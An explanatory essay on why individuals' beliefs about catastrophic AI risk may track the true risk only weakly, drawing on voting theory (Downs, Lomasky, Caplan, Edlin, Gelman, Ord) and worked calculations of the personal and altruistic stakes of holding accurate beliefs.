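# Why one person's beliefs about AI risk may follow the true risk only weakly: the comparison with voters

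## What does the comparison between voters and people judging AI risk claim?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence kills a large part of humanity, or in the extreme case all of it, or permanently disempowers it. People disagree widely about how large this chance is. A common response to the arguments for the risk concerns human behaviour more than technology. It holds that avoiding such a catastrophe is in everyone's interest, so people would not let it happen if the danger were real.

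"AI risk and the rational voter", a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, compares people judging AI risk to voters. Voters share an interest in good government, yet many know little about policies, politicians or basic political procedure, and they respond to a candidate's charisma or height. The post argues that this is unsurprising, because one vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who gets the issues wrong loses almost nothing. A person judging AI risk is in much the same position. Being right will probably not change what happens to them, so they can believe whatever is comfortable or fits their loyalties.

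The comparison draws on three ideas from the economic study of politics: rational ignorance, expressive voting and rational irrationality. They are easy to confuse, but each is a different account of how voters think. One example can illustrate all three. Suppose a voter must choose between a candidate who would raise tariffs on imports and one who would lower them, and that lower tariffs would in fact leave her $1,000 better off.

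### Rational ignorance

In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs, in *Economic Theory of Political Action*, asked how much a sensible citizen would learn before voting. He applied the ordinary economic rule that people should keep gathering information as long as the benefit outweighs what they give up to get it, which is mostly time. The benefit is a better decision, but a better vote, unlike a better purchase, changes what the voter gets only if it decides the election. To value an evening spent studying tariffs, the trade voter therefore has to multiply the $1,000 by the probability that her vote changes the result, called its decisiveness. If that probability were one in a million, the evening would be worth a tenth of a cent.

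Downs concluded that most citizens have no good reason to seek out political information in order to vote. He made exceptions for people who enjoy being well informed, expect a very close election, or want to sway their neighbours' votes or lobby the government. He also pointed out that everybody picks up "free" information from conversation, the newspaper at the barber's and the car radio. So the trade voter will know something about tariffs, but she won't go looking for more.

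Every citizen would gain from a well-informed electorate, whether or not she studied the issues herself. If the other voters are well informed, the trade voter gets good policy anyway, and if they are not, her own reading cannot produce it. Downs called becoming informed "collectively rational, but individually irrational". This partly answers the question about catastrophe, because everyone may share an interest without any one person having a reason to act on it.

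Surveys of political knowledge fit the theory. *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, a set of encyclopedia entries by the economist Bryan Caplan, reproduces figures showing that 94% of American adults knew that a president's term lasts four years, but only 52% knew that each state has two senators and 30% knew the length of a House term. The figures cannot show why people know so little. Some people may find politics dull, and would still find it dull if their votes counted for more.

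### Expressive voting

Downs's reasoning has trouble explaining why so many people vote. OpenStax's *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections*, a textbook chapter, extends rational ignorance to turnout, saying that people stay at home if voting is too burdensome or they expect their vote not to matter. Yet tens of millions of people vote. The philosopher Loren Lomasky tried to explain this in Reason's *The Booth and Consequences*, written during the 1992 presidential campaign. He compared voters to football fans, who cheer without expecting one more shout to tip the game, and to people who send get-well cards, usually without estimating the medical effect. Both value the act itself, and Lomasky proposed that people mostly vote for the same reason. Voting for the satisfaction of stating a view or an identity, rather than to change the result, is called expressive voting.

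Lomasky gives the example of a referendum on taxing everyone $100 to help poor people abroad, in which each voter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome. The expected cost of voting in favour is then one cent. If each voter gets a dollar's worth of satisfaction from expressing support for the poor, the tax passes unanimously, even though every one of them would have rejected it if the choice had been theirs alone. Lomasky applies the same reasoning to malice, with the example of a German voter in 1933 who would never make the sacrifices needed to persecute Jews himself but can vote for the Nazis without sacrificing anything. *Democracy and Decision* (Brennan and Lomasky, 1994) develops the general theory, in which fully rational voters do not consistently vote for the outcomes they prefer.

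On this account, the trade voter may know that tariffs will cost her $1,000 and still vote for them, to stand by steelworkers or to feel patriotic. Her vote no longer follows her interests, even though her belief about tariffs is accurate.

Hamlin and Jennings (2011) acknowledge in *Expressive Political Behaviour* that critics often call the expressive theory of voting ad hoc, and that no definition of expressive behaviour is widely accepted. If an unseen satisfaction can explain any odd vote after the fact, the theory rules out very little. It also concerns what people do in public. Applied to AI, it could explain why someone shares or mocks an alarming article, but not what that person privately thinks.

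### Rational irrationality

Caplan extended the argument from votes to beliefs. In *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, Caplan (2001) set out to explain why political and religious beliefs combine low information with systematic bias and high certainty. Ignorance explains only the low information, since a voter who simply hadn't read about tariffs should be unsure about them. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), an essay that preceded his book of the same name, Caplan observed that people who have barely looked at a subject are often confident about it and get angry when contradicted.

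Caplan's explanation is that people hold some false beliefs because they are pleasant. Blaming foreigners for economic trouble, for example, feels better than blaming oneself. Mistakes also differ in how much they harm the person who makes them. A person who underestimates the dangers of heavy drinking can ruin their life, while a person who underestimates the benefits of immigration will probably live as they would have otherwise. People give up pleasant errors that would harm them a lot and indulge in those that would harm them little. Caplan calls this rational irrationality.

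So Caplan's trade voter sincerely thinks that tariffs make the country richer. His encyclopedia entry works through her situation. Tariffs cost her $1,000 if they become law, believing in them gives her $10 worth of comfort, and *p* is the probability that her vote decides the matter. She does better by keeping the belief as long as

−$1,000 × *p* + $10 > 0,

which holds whenever *p* is below 1%. In a large election it always is. If all voters are in her position, tariffs win unanimously and each person ends up $990 worse off.

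Her irrationality is selective. When she shops for a washing machine, she compares price and quality and hardly notices where the factory is, because she would bear the consequences of a mistake. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), Caplan finds the same pattern in Stalin. The Soviet state made the quack biology of Trofim Lysenko official doctrine, thousands of geneticists and plant biologists lost their posts, and agriculture suffered. Marxist philosophers also held that relativity and quantum mechanics contradicted Lenin. But when Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the atomic project, asked its chief scientist about this, the scientist told him that rejecting the theories would mean giving up the bomb. The authorities abruptly cancelled the conference that was to begin the purge of physics. Caplan reads this as Stalin tolerating bad biology because he could live with the consequences, which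 he could not do with bad physics. He grants that cases like this illustrate his theory but don't prove it.

Caplan's systematic evidence comes from a 1996 survey that asked 1,510 randomly chosen Americans and 250 economists with doctorates the same questions. The two groups differed significantly on 34 of 37 questions, and the public was much more pessimistic about international trade. Adjusting for income, job security and ideology did not remove the gap. These results are good evidence that the public's errors lean in one direction, provided the economists are right, but they are weaker evidence about the cause.

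The philosopher and the economist need not agree on motives here, and one of Caplan's critics suspected a simpler cause, ignorance. *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), a reply to Caplan's essay, describes a conference at which economists attributed support for foreign aid to its supporters' unsavoury motives, such as the pleasure of feeling good. But someone who has never heard the economists' case for trade can be wrong about tariffs without getting any comfort from the error.

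The same ambiguity affects beliefs about AI. A person who dismisses the risk may never have heard a serious argument for it, may be signalling that they belong to a group that scoffs at it, or may have heard the arguments and found them too unpleasant to take in. Better information would help someone who hasn't heard the arguments but would do little for someone who is only signalling, and someone protecting a comfortable belief might well resist it.

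Caplan's theory also takes as given that some beliefs are more attractive than others. Lofthouse (2026) suggests looking for the origin of these attractions in people's moral sentiments, and describes the work as a preliminary step. Their origin in beliefs about AI risk is still an open question. The term "expressive pull" covers the comfort, approval and identity that draw a belief towards a position regardless of the evidence.

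### Two meanings of "rational"

The two words in "rational irrationality" refer to different standards, so the phrase is not a contradiction. Epistemic rationality means believing what the evidence supports, and instrumental rationality means serving one's own ends. Caplan's trade voter is epistemically irrational but instrumentally rational, because her false belief comforts her and does her almost no harm.

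The LessWrong post uses "rational" in the instrumental sense. A belief or action is rational if it serves the interests a person would admit to if they were honest about what they wanted. The author thinks actions reveal these interests better than stated goals do. So when the author writes that ordinary people have no obvious rational need for correct views on AI risk, the author is not defending their reasoning. Readers who take "rational" in the epistemic sense will misread this as a claim that the evidence justifies dismissing the risk.

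The definition also includes selfless interests, which complicates the argument. The trade voter in the example cares only about her own $1,000. Someone who cares about everyone alive multiplies the same tiny probability by a far larger stake, so the product may no longer be negligible.

### What it means for a belief to track the risk

A belief about AI risk *tracks* the risk if it would have been different had the risk, or the evidence for it, been different. A belief can be correct without tracking the risk, just as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is correct in a room that happens to be at 20 degrees. For example, someone who dismisses AI risk because worrying about it seems embarrassing will be right if the risk is small, but would have dismissed it even if it were large.

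It is tempting to say instead that beliefs and the risk are poorly correlated. Correlation needs two things that vary, however, and at any given moment there is only one true level of AI risk. The idea makes sense once something is allowed to change:

- **The state of the world.** Imagine a world in which advanced AI is easy to control and another in which it is not, with a person's friends, job and politics the same in both. Does she hold the same opinion in each?
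- **Time.** When new evidence arrives, alarming or reassuring, does her opinion move in the right direction?
- **The question.** Across many dangers, such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, does she give higher estimates where the evidence for danger is stronger?

The definition concerns different states of the world, but nobody can rerun history with a different level of risk. Researchers instead look at how opinions change over time and at answers to many questions. Both are imperfect substitutes. For example, an opinion can shift just after new evidence appears because a politician happened to take up the issue that week.

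As an example of a belief that fails the test, the post cites the admiration some people on the far left have for Stalin. The author doubts that learning of a new side effect, good or bad, of one of his policies would change their opinion of him at all. Most beliefs are less insulated from new information. Downs's free stream of information reaches even people who never look anything up, so an ordinary person's view of AI can respond a little to events without any effort. It is plausible that such views track the true risk only weakly, but it would be hard to defend the claim that they don't track it at all.

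### The argument in steps

People don't vote on whether AI is dangerous, so the comparison needs an argument that also applies outside elections. Caplan's book provides one. A driver's exhaust might do the driver a tenth of a cent of harm. If it does the same harm to each of 999,999 other people, the total damage is $1,000. Errors can work the same way whenever one person makes the mistake and many people share the harm. Caplan finds a small version of this in hiring committees, where each member has only a slight influence on the decision. Beliefs about AI risk fit this description if the following holds.

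1. One person's opinions and actions are very unlikely to change whether an AI catastrophe happens.
2. A wrong belief about the risk therefore costs that person almost nothing, while a well-informed one takes real effort.
3. Beliefs about AI risk bring other rewards and penalties. They can be comforting, they can flatter a person's picture of themselves, and they can make the person look clever or look like a crank.
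4. Where error is cheap, people let these rewards settle what they believe, or they ignore the subject.
5. The rewards depend little on how large the risk really is.
6. Most people's beliefs about AI risk therefore track the risk only weakly, and a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe does not ensure that people will recognise one coming.

The post's conclusion requires that the rewards depend little on the real risk, though the post does not say so explicitly. Suppose that worrying about AI became respectable just when the evidence grew stronger, because well-informed people changed their minds and others copied them. Then a person who cared only about fitting in would form beliefs that followed the evidence without reading any of it. Social pressure weakens the link between beliefs and the true risk only where the people exerting it hold views that don't follow the evidence.

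Accurate beliefs about a danger would make it easier to prevent, but they would not be enough. Someone fully convinced that AI threatens humanity still faces Downs's problem when deciding whether to spend a weekend campaigning, because their help will probably not change whether the campaign succeeds.

The comparison with elections also makes the AI case look better than it is in one respect. Lomasky, replying to Caplan in Cato Unbound's *Caplan's Republic* (2006), agreed that citizens vent their prejudices more than they weigh evidence, but added that their passions help hold governments to account. Voters who understand little about policy can still throw out a government they dislike, as long as there is a next election. People who wait for a catastrophe before changing their minds about AI may have no later chance to act.

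### From ordinary citizens to decision-makers

Most people have no particular financial stake in AI and almost no influence over it. They are the closest match to voters, and the author thinks they would probably serve their own goals best by ignoring the subject.

Other people have modest reasons to dismiss the risk. For some, accepting it would conflict with an ideology they already hold. A typical shareholder in Alphabet or Nvidia earns a little from the growth of AI. On this account, even a small gain is enough to make someone dismiss the risk, because they have no comparable incentive to take it seriously.

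Employees of AI companies have much more at stake. The author compares them to party operatives or backbench legislators, who are closer to power than voters but still rarely decide anything alone. In the post's hypothetical case, even a worker who added 0.001% to the risk of extinction might treat that increase as zero when their career depends on it.

The comparison with voters does not apply to the few people who can change the outcome, who are heads of AI laboratories, senior politicians and certain employees. Their mistakes could have large consequences, including for themselves, so what they do can't be explained by their errors having little effect. The author suggests that some of them, if reckless enough, might see the danger and accept it for what they stand to gain. This explanation is about greed and appetite for risk, and it could be true even if their beliefs tracked the risk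 perfectly.

### What the argument leaves open

The comparison with voters does not show how large the risk from AI is. Caplan can call voters mistaken about trade because he treats economists' consensus as the standard for what is correct. The claim about AI risk does not require such a standard, because how people arrive at their beliefs does not depend on which beliefs are true. Likewise, showing that someone holds an opinion because it is comfortable does not show that the opinion is wrong.

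The comparison doesn't require anyone to calculate the odds. Caplan describes rationality as being on standby, meaning that people go along with whatever feels best and think harder when they sense that a mistake could hurt them. He rejects the idea that they first work out the truth and then decide to forget it. His theory still requires some awareness of the stakes, which people who say that every vote matters may not have. Caplan replies that they act as if they knew better, since few would pay much for the right to vote. The post's author doesn't assume this awareness. A shopper who picks bad fruit finds out and chooses differently next time, and farmers learn when to plant partly by copying others who did well. No comparable experience corrects a voter, or a person with a mistaken view of AI, whether or not they have ever thought about the odds.

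The comparison also leaves open whether people overestimate or underestimate AI risk. In Caplan's account, voters err in the same direction on trade, and his case against democracy depends on this because errors in opposite directions could cancel out. Beliefs about AI risk can follow the true risk weakly without sharing a direction of error. The post's specific examples all concern people who dismiss the risk, but alarm can also be attractive, because people may enjoy feeling that they see what others miss or being among those who share their worry. If a person loses little by wrongly dismissing the risk, they lose equally little by exaggerating it.

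## What does a wrong belief about AI risk cost the person who holds it?

The comparison with voters depends on the claim that a person loses almost nothing by being wrong about AI risk. Political scientists have a standard way to calculate what a vote is worth to the voter, and the same method gives a rough figure for a belief about AI.

### The value of a vote

The political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook set out the usual formula in 1968. A person's reward from voting, *R*, is

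*R* = *pB* − *C* + *D*.

As before, *p* is the probability that the vote decides the election, and *B* is how much better off the voter would be if her preferred candidate won. *C* is the cost of voting, mostly time and effort. *D* is whatever she gets from the act itself, whoever wins, such as the satisfaction of doing a duty or expressing a view. Downs's rational ignorance follows from *pB* being small, while expressive voting is a theory about *D*.

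*Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) gives an example of how small *pB* can be. Suppose a million people vote, and forecasters expect each of two candidates to get between 47% and 53%. The lead could then fall anywhere in a range 12 points wide, or 120,000 votes, so the chance that one vote decides the result is about 1 in 120,000. Even if the outcome were worth $10,000 to a voter, her chance of deciding it would be worth about 8 cents.

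### How likely one vote is to decide an election

Exact ties are so rare in large elections that researchers have to estimate *p* from forecasts. In a US presidential election, nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state. One person's vote therefore matters only if the state is tied and its electoral votes settle the national result. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) multiplied the probabilities of these two events, using state forecasts from a week before the 2008 election. The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

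A forecaster who posts as pakremp repeated the calculation for 2016 with simulated elections, and Gelman (2016) published the results shortly before the vote. They counted how often neither candidate could win without a given state, then used those simulations to estimate the chance of an exact tie there. The results differed enormously between states.

| State, 2016 | Chance that the state is critical | Chance of a tie if it is | Chance that one vote decides |
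|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 4% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Pennsylvania | 17% | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| California | 61% | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 7 billion |
| Oklahoma | 3% | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 30 billion |

California was critical in most simulations because it has so many electoral votes, but it leaned so heavily towards one party that a tie there was almost impossible. A vote in California was about 7,000 times less likely to decide the election than one in New Hampshire. The trade voter's one-in-a-million chance is about right for a voter in New Hampshire. If she had voted in Oklahoma, her chance of saving $1,000 would have been worth about three millionths of a cent.

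Some philosophers have put the probability that one vote decides an election far lower. *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (Barnett 2020) discusses an example from the philosopher Jason Brennan in which 122 million people vote and each has a 50.5% chance of supporting the better candidate. Her victory would be worth $33 billion to the public, yet the expected value of one more vote for her is $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰. The number is so small because the example treats votes as independent tosses of a coin whose bias is known exactly. Over 122 million tosses, her share would almost certainly be very close to 50.5%, so a tie would be practically impossible.

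Real forecasters never know the bias that precisely. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, derives a minimum value for *p* without assuming that they do. His one substantive assumption is that the probabilities of different vote shares form a single hill, with the likeliest results at the top. The peak can't be on both sides of 50%, so on at least one side the results become likelier, or at least no less likely, all the way up to a tie. With *n* voters there are about *n*/2 possible results on that side, and their combined probability is at least *u*, the underdog's chance of winning. A tie must be at least as likely as the average of them, which gives

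*p* ≥ 2*u*/*n*.

If the underdog has a 10% chance, one vote has at least a 1 in 5*n* chance of deciding the election. Ord also points to a real case that, under Brennan's model, should not have happened within the lifetime of the universe. In 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had almost 2.5 million voters, depended on a single vote in one district.

In a competitive election with a simple majority rule, then, *p* is roughly one divided by the number of voters, which is small but not absurdly small. The difference between small and absurdly small hardly matters to a selfish voter, for whom a tenth of a cent and a millionth of a cent are both negligible, but it matters a great deal to an altruistic one.

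### The citizen's stake in AI risk

Nobody has measured how much one citizen's belief affects the risk from AI. Suppose that a citizen with a well-founded belief acts on it by voting, talking to friends and answering surveys, and that this lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 8 billion, or one divided by roughly the number of people alive.

Converting this into money requires a value for the citizen's life. Governments use the value of a statistical life, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains with an example. Suppose 100,000 people would pay $100 each, on average, to lower their own chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million for one fewer expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. This figure suits the calculation here because it is a price for small reductions in risk. The EPA stresses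 that it is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

At $10 million, the citizen's selfish stake is

$10,000,000 × 1/8,000,000,000 = $0.00125,

or an eighth of a cent. Current official values are somewhat higher. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million, and Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, gives $14.1 million as the US health department's central estimate. Either figure raises the stake to about 0.18 cents.

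The health department also values an hour of unpaid time at $20.27, so 0.18 cents is the value of about a third of a second of reading. A full hour of reading would be worth it only if it lowered the citizen's own chance of dying by about 1 in 700,000, more than 11,000 times the effect in the example.

These numbers are rough, because the EPA's illustration concerns a risk 80,000 times larger and people may not value much smaller risks in strict proportion. Most people also care about their families, but a citizen who valued five relatives' lives as highly as her own would still have only about a cent at stake. If her view of AI gives her even a few cents' worth of comfort or approval, *D* is larger than *pB*.

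### Why the answer changes for an altruist

So far *B* has included only what the person herself stands to gain, with at most a few relatives added. Edlin and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because rational people need not be selfish. They divide the benefit into two parts:

*B* = *B*<sub>self</sub> + *αNB*<sub>soc</sub>.

*N* is the number of people the election affects, *B*<sub>soc</sub> is the average benefit per person, and *α* is how much the voter cares about a stranger's gain compared with her own. In a larger country each vote is less likely to be decisive, but more people benefit if it is, and the two effects roughly cancel.

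Suppose that a third of the population votes in the earlier election and that electing the better candidate is worth $10 to each citizen. One vote then has an expected value of $250 to other people, whether the country has three million people or 300 million. A voter who values strangers' gains at a tenth of her own (*α* = 0.1) should be willing to bear up to $25 in costs to cast it.

Barnett reaches a similar conclusion for a voter who counts everyone's interests equally. Voting is worthwhile for her if the chance of a decisive vote is at least one divided by the number of citizens and the better candidate's average benefit to each citizen is more than twice the cost of voting. The factor of two applies because, without her vote, a coin toss would settle the tie and her candidate would win half the time anyway. Barnett thinks both conditions often hold. The US government collects about $10,000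 a year in taxes per citizen, so a candidate who spent it 5% more efficiently would be worth $500 a year to each citizen.

In the AI example, the change in probability and the size of the population cancel exactly, because lowering the chance that 8 billion people die by 1 in 8 billion saves one expected life. At the official values, the citizen's belief is worth 0.18 cents to her and about $14 million to humanity. An hour of reading would be worth her time even if she cared about each stranger only 1/700,000 as much as she cares about herself.

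Edlin and colleagues conclude that in large elections, voting and gathering information are rational only to the extent that people are unselfish. This undermines the claim that ignorance about AI risk is rational for ordinary people.

There is some evidence that people think about politics this way. Edlin and colleagues cite the 2001 British Election Study, in which 66% of respondents considered political activity a good way to get benefits for groups people care about, such as pensioners, but only 25% considered it a good way to get benefits for themselves and their families. Turnout is also higher when people expect a close election, as it should be if voters care about affecting the result. But close elections also get more publicity, and Edlin and colleagues accept that psychological theories could explain turnout just as well. People may also say they care about pensioners without making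 the much greater effort to study pension policy.

### Why an altruist might still not look into it

People may be much less altruistic than the example assumes. A citizen with *α* = 0.1 would value one expected life at $1.4 million and should be prepared to spend years on AI risk, but very few people make sacrifices on that scale for strangers. If *α* were only 1 in 10,000, she would still value that life at about $1,400, enough to justify 70 hours of her time. Limited altruism can therefore explain why most people don't devote their careers to AI risk, but not why they would spend no time on it, unless their real influence is far below 1 in 8 billion.

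People may also fail to care in proportion to the number of lives at stake. Suppose someone feels that the deaths of 8 billion people are no worse than the deaths of a thousand. Even if she cares about each of those thousand as much as she cares about herself, her stake is less than $2. People can be just as insensitive to differences between small probabilities. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, Gelman (2024) responds to the view that the exact size of a chance doesn't matter once it is below 1 in 10,000. He grants that this may make sense as psychology, but points out that the difference between one in a million and one in a billion is important when multiplied by a very large benefit.

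Whether this insensitivity makes ignorance rational depends on what the person wants. If actions reveal interests, as the LessWrong post argues, someone who ignores large numbers doesn't care much about them. But if asked, she might agree that eight billion deaths are far worse than a thousand. In that case her ignorance works against her own aims, and is a common mistake rather than a sensible way to save effort.

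Knowing which actions help is also difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016) describes the power of a vote as double-edged, since a vote that can do a lot of good can do as much harm if the voter is wrong. Suppose the citizen picks the helpful side of an AI policy question with probability *q*, and would do equal damage by picking the other side. Her expected effect is then 2*q* − 1 lives. If she is right 60% of the time, she saves a fifth of a life on average, and if she is only guessing, she saves none. People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about what to do. Some think a pause in one country would reduce the risk, and others think it would let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead.

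Critics of the altruistic case for voting make this point. *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (2020), a blog post about effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, complains that they often guess how much better one candidate would be, though they would not choose a charity that way. The philosopher Christopher Freiman, quoted on the economics site Econlib, compares voting to the SAT, the American university entrance exam. The exam takes a few hours, but doing well on it takes years of study, and he thinks the same is true of voting.

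Barnett's defence of voting assumes a well-informed voter. Barnett mainly addresses whether voting is rational given what voters ought to believe, rather than what they actually believe. The defence therefore does not settle whether people have good reason to become informed about AI risk, which is the question in dispute here.

But uncertainty can be a reason to learn more. If an evening's reading raised the citizen's chance of picking the helpful side from 50% to 51%, it would be worth a fiftieth of an expected life, or about $280,000 at the official value. The reply works only if study rarely improves people's judgement, or if it takes so long that the time would do more good elsewhere. Freiman's *A Quick Argument Against Voting* defends the second possibility for politics in general, arguing that most people should move the time they spend on political news, online discussion and voting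 to more effective private ways of helping others. An altruist could reasonably ignore AI risk for that reason, but she would first need to know enough about it to compare it with the alternatives.

None of these replies restores the simple argument that ignorance about AI risk is rational because the stake is a fraction of a cent. For altruists, the case for ignorance depends on much less certain claims about how far their concern extends and how much good their efforts would do. Still, the comparison with voters is mainly about how people behave. An altruist who never multiplies a tiny probability by eight billion lives may give AI as little attention as a selfish person would.

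### Beliefs about AI that affect private decisions

Some beliefs about AI do have consequences for the person who holds them. A student who spends two years training as a translator may lose those years and the tuition fees if she underestimates how well AI will translate by the time she graduates. Unlike a voter, she makes the decision alone, so *p* in the formula is close to 1 and she has a selfish reason to estimate this accurately. The same applies to a worker deciding how much to save in case of losing a job.

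A correct belief about extinction offers no comparable protection. A person who foresees the danger still dies along with those who dismissed it, unless enough other people act. A correct belief might help somewhat in a catastrophe that leaves survivors, because the person could store supplies or move somewhere remote.

Beliefs about extinction can still affect how people plan their lives. A person who expects a catastrophe within 20 years might save less for retirement, choose work on AI safety over a better-paid job, or decide not to have children. Acting on a wrong belief can harm them, and with saving, exaggerating the risk can be worse than dismissing it. Someone who stops saving because of a false alarm may reach old age in poverty, while someone who wrongly dismisses the danger loses only the pleasures they could have bought with their savings.

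Ordinary disagreements about the size of the risk make much less difference to private plans. If a worker thinks there is a 2% chance that a catastrophe will prevent her retirement, each dollar she saves has a 98% chance of being there when she needs it, leaving other dangers aside. If she thinks the risk is 10%, that chance falls to 90%. Few people would change their pension contributions much over that difference, even though one estimate is five times the other. People who plan around extreme beliefs about extinction suffer for it, but they have little reason to choose carefully between 2% and 10%.

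What someone learns for private reasons can also inform their beliefs about AI risk. The student who studies AI translation to plan her career learns something about how fast AI is improving, which is relevant to the larger risk. She learns less about whether people could control much more capable systems, because her choice of career doesn't depend on that.

### Where the comparison with voting is weak

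An election has a fixed date, a short list of options and a rule for counting votes, but there is no such procedure for beliefs about AI risk. Ord's minimum for the power of a vote follows from the counting rule, so it can't support the figure of 1 in 8 billion, which could be far too high or far too low.

An average can also hide large differences between people. Ord warns that, despite his result, voting may not be worthwhile for people in safe seats, because a few voters in marginal seats may have most of the influence. Influence over AI is probably at least as uneven. Most people live in countries without a leading AI developer, and they may be more like voters in Oklahoma than voters in New Hampshire. An employee at a leading developer or a member of a small citizens' assembly on AI may have far more influence.

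Opinions can have influence even without a ballot. Even in elections, recounts mean that no single vote count sharply separates winning from losing. As Ord explains, one more vote in a close race slightly changes the chance of getting or surviving a recount, and its expected effect is about the same as it would be without recounts. Public opinion could affect AI policy in a similarly gradual way. Edlin and colleagues regard answering a poll as political participation, because politicians take notice of the results. They point out that in the 1950s, when polls were rare, one of a thousand respondents had a real chance of moving a published figure from 49% to 50%. But small shifts in support don't always matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, political scientists have looked for evidence that a bigger winning margin helps politicians get more done, and they now reject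 the idea.

People can also put off forming a view on AI indefinitely, whereas voters face a deadline on election day. Campaigns spend heavily to get voters' attention before then.

The simple formula leaves out the spread of opinions. Edlin and colleagues cite research by the political scientist James Fowler suggesting that one person's decision to vote can prompt others in their social network to vote too. Suppose that each person who comes to a well-founded view of AI risk persuades 0.9 other people on average. The chain then reaches ten people, including the first, and the selfish stake rises from 0.18 cents to just under 2 cents. This is still far too little to pay for an hour's reading. To justify the hour on selfish grounds alone, a person would need as much influence as 11,000 ordinary citizens, which a popular journalist might have but most people do not. Mistaken views can spread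 in the same way, so a large audience also increases the harm that a careless opinion can do.

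## How does a low cost of error weaken the link between belief and truth?

Being wrong about AI risk costs a selfish citizen a fraction of a cent. Caplan's theory is that people hold pleasant but false beliefs more often when being wrong costs them less, just as they buy more oranges when the price falls.

### The demand for irrationality

In *Rational Irrationality*, a chapter of his 2007 book, Caplan draws a demand curve for irrationality. The quantity is how far a person's belief departs from the unbiased, rational one, and the price is the wealth she gives up by moving one step further from it. His example is a surgeon who would like to think he operates just as well when drunk. Acting on that belief would bring lawsuits and drive away patients, so he gives it up. But he can vote based on equally mistaken beliefs about economics without losing anything.

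The curve assumes that people have preferences about what to believe, which some economists doubt. Caplan's evidence for such preferences is partly testimony. Whittaker Chambers, an American who abandoned communism, wrote that he did so "slowly, reluctantly, in agony". The mathematician John Nash, who had schizophrenia, called his remissions interludes of "enforced rationality". Caplan also thinks that some errors are too flattering to be accidents. A man with delusions about his identity may think he is Napoleon, but he is unlikely to think he is Napoleon's dishwasher. These cases are good evidence that people can prefer some beliefs to others, but not of how strong those preferences are in ordinary people.

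Economists usually assume that people never want to be irrational, even when it would do them no harm. Caplan's theory requires only a small departure from this assumption, which he calls near-neoclassical demand: people are often irrational when it does them no harm, but stop when the harm is noticeable. In the paper *Rational Irrationality*, Caplan (2000) argued that small departures of this kind could account for many of the anomalies psychologists find in experiments.

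Some people seem willing to accept larger losses than that for a pleasant belief. Murphy (2016), in *The willingness-to-pay for Caplanian irrationality*, points to shoppers who pay extra for local produce and to parents who don't vaccinate their children. But it can be hard to tell how much harm an error does, as the second example shows. *AI risk and the rational voter* counts false beliefs about vaccines among the errors that do the believer little harm, because an unvaccinated child is fairly safe when everyone else's children are vaccinated. If Murphy is right, pleasant errors about AI could also survive in private decisions where they do some harm, such as the choice of a career.

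*Myth of the Rational Academic*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the economist Tyler Cowen on a different problem. If voters lose nothing by being irrational, he asked, what stops them from being disastrously irrational? Many people believe in astrology, but few demand that their leaders use it. Caplan's chapter compares the voter to a diner at an all-you-can-eat buffet, who stops when another bite would bring no more pleasure. This answers Cowen only in part, because the theory does not predict how much irrationality a voter will want before stopping. That depends on the person's tastes. Someone with no feelings about AI, for example, would gain nothing from a distorted view of it, even if they also lost nothing by holding one.

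Other people's reactions also affect the consequences of holding a belief. Caplan imagines a man alone on a desert island, who can safely believe almost anything about history. When a second person arrives, odd views may lose him some respect. The danger comes from disagreeing with the newcomer, whether or not he is right, so if the newcomer's views are bizarre, accurate views will get him into trouble.

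### How much is it worth learning?

A small model illustrates how these forces combine. It is not part of Caplan's theory, and nobody has measured its quantities for beliefs about AI.

Suppose a person starts out knowing only that the true level of risk could lie above or below some middle value. Risk is measured in units that make the variance of the truth, its average squared distance from the middle value, equal to 1. An error costs her *s* times its square, so an error twice as large costs four times as much. If she learns nothing and believes the middle value, her expected cost is *s*, so perfect knowledge could be worth at most *s* to her.

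She can also buy information, in the form of an estimate that is right on average but noisy. Its precision is *t*, which means that its errors have variance 1/*t*, and each unit of precision costs her *c* in time and effort. If the truth and the noise both follow bell curves, combining the estimate with her starting view in the best way leaves her with an expected squared error of 1/(1 + *t*). The first unit of precision therefore halves her uncertainty, and it takes two more units to halve it again. Her total expected cost is

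*s*/(1 + *t*) + *ct*.

A little more precision saves her *s*/(1 + *t*)² per unit and costs her *c* per unit. She does best to stop where the two are equal, which gives

1 + *t* = √(*s*/*c*).

If *s* is no greater than *c*, even the first bit of information costs more than it saves, and she buys none.

The next step is to work out how closely her belief follows the truth. Correlation measures this on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two move in perfect proportion. Since there is only one actual level of AI risk, the correlation here is across the levels that it might have had. Her belief has variance *t*/(1 + *t*), and so does the part of it that moves with the truth, so the correlation is √(*t*/(1 + *t*)). Substituting the best choice of *t* gives

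correlation = √(1 − √(*c*/*s*)).

The correlation is 0.71 when *s*/*c* is 4 and 0.95 when it is 100. When *s*/*c* is 1, the formula gives 0, because she learns nothing and her belief stays at the middle value whatever the truth is.

For the selfish citizen, *s* is about 0.18 cents. At $20.27 an hour, a minute of her time is worth about 34 cents. Even if one minute of reading gave her a whole unit of precision, *s*/*c* would be about 0.005, far below the level at which she would start to read. An altruist's *s* could be millions of times larger, for the reasons Edlin and colleagues give.

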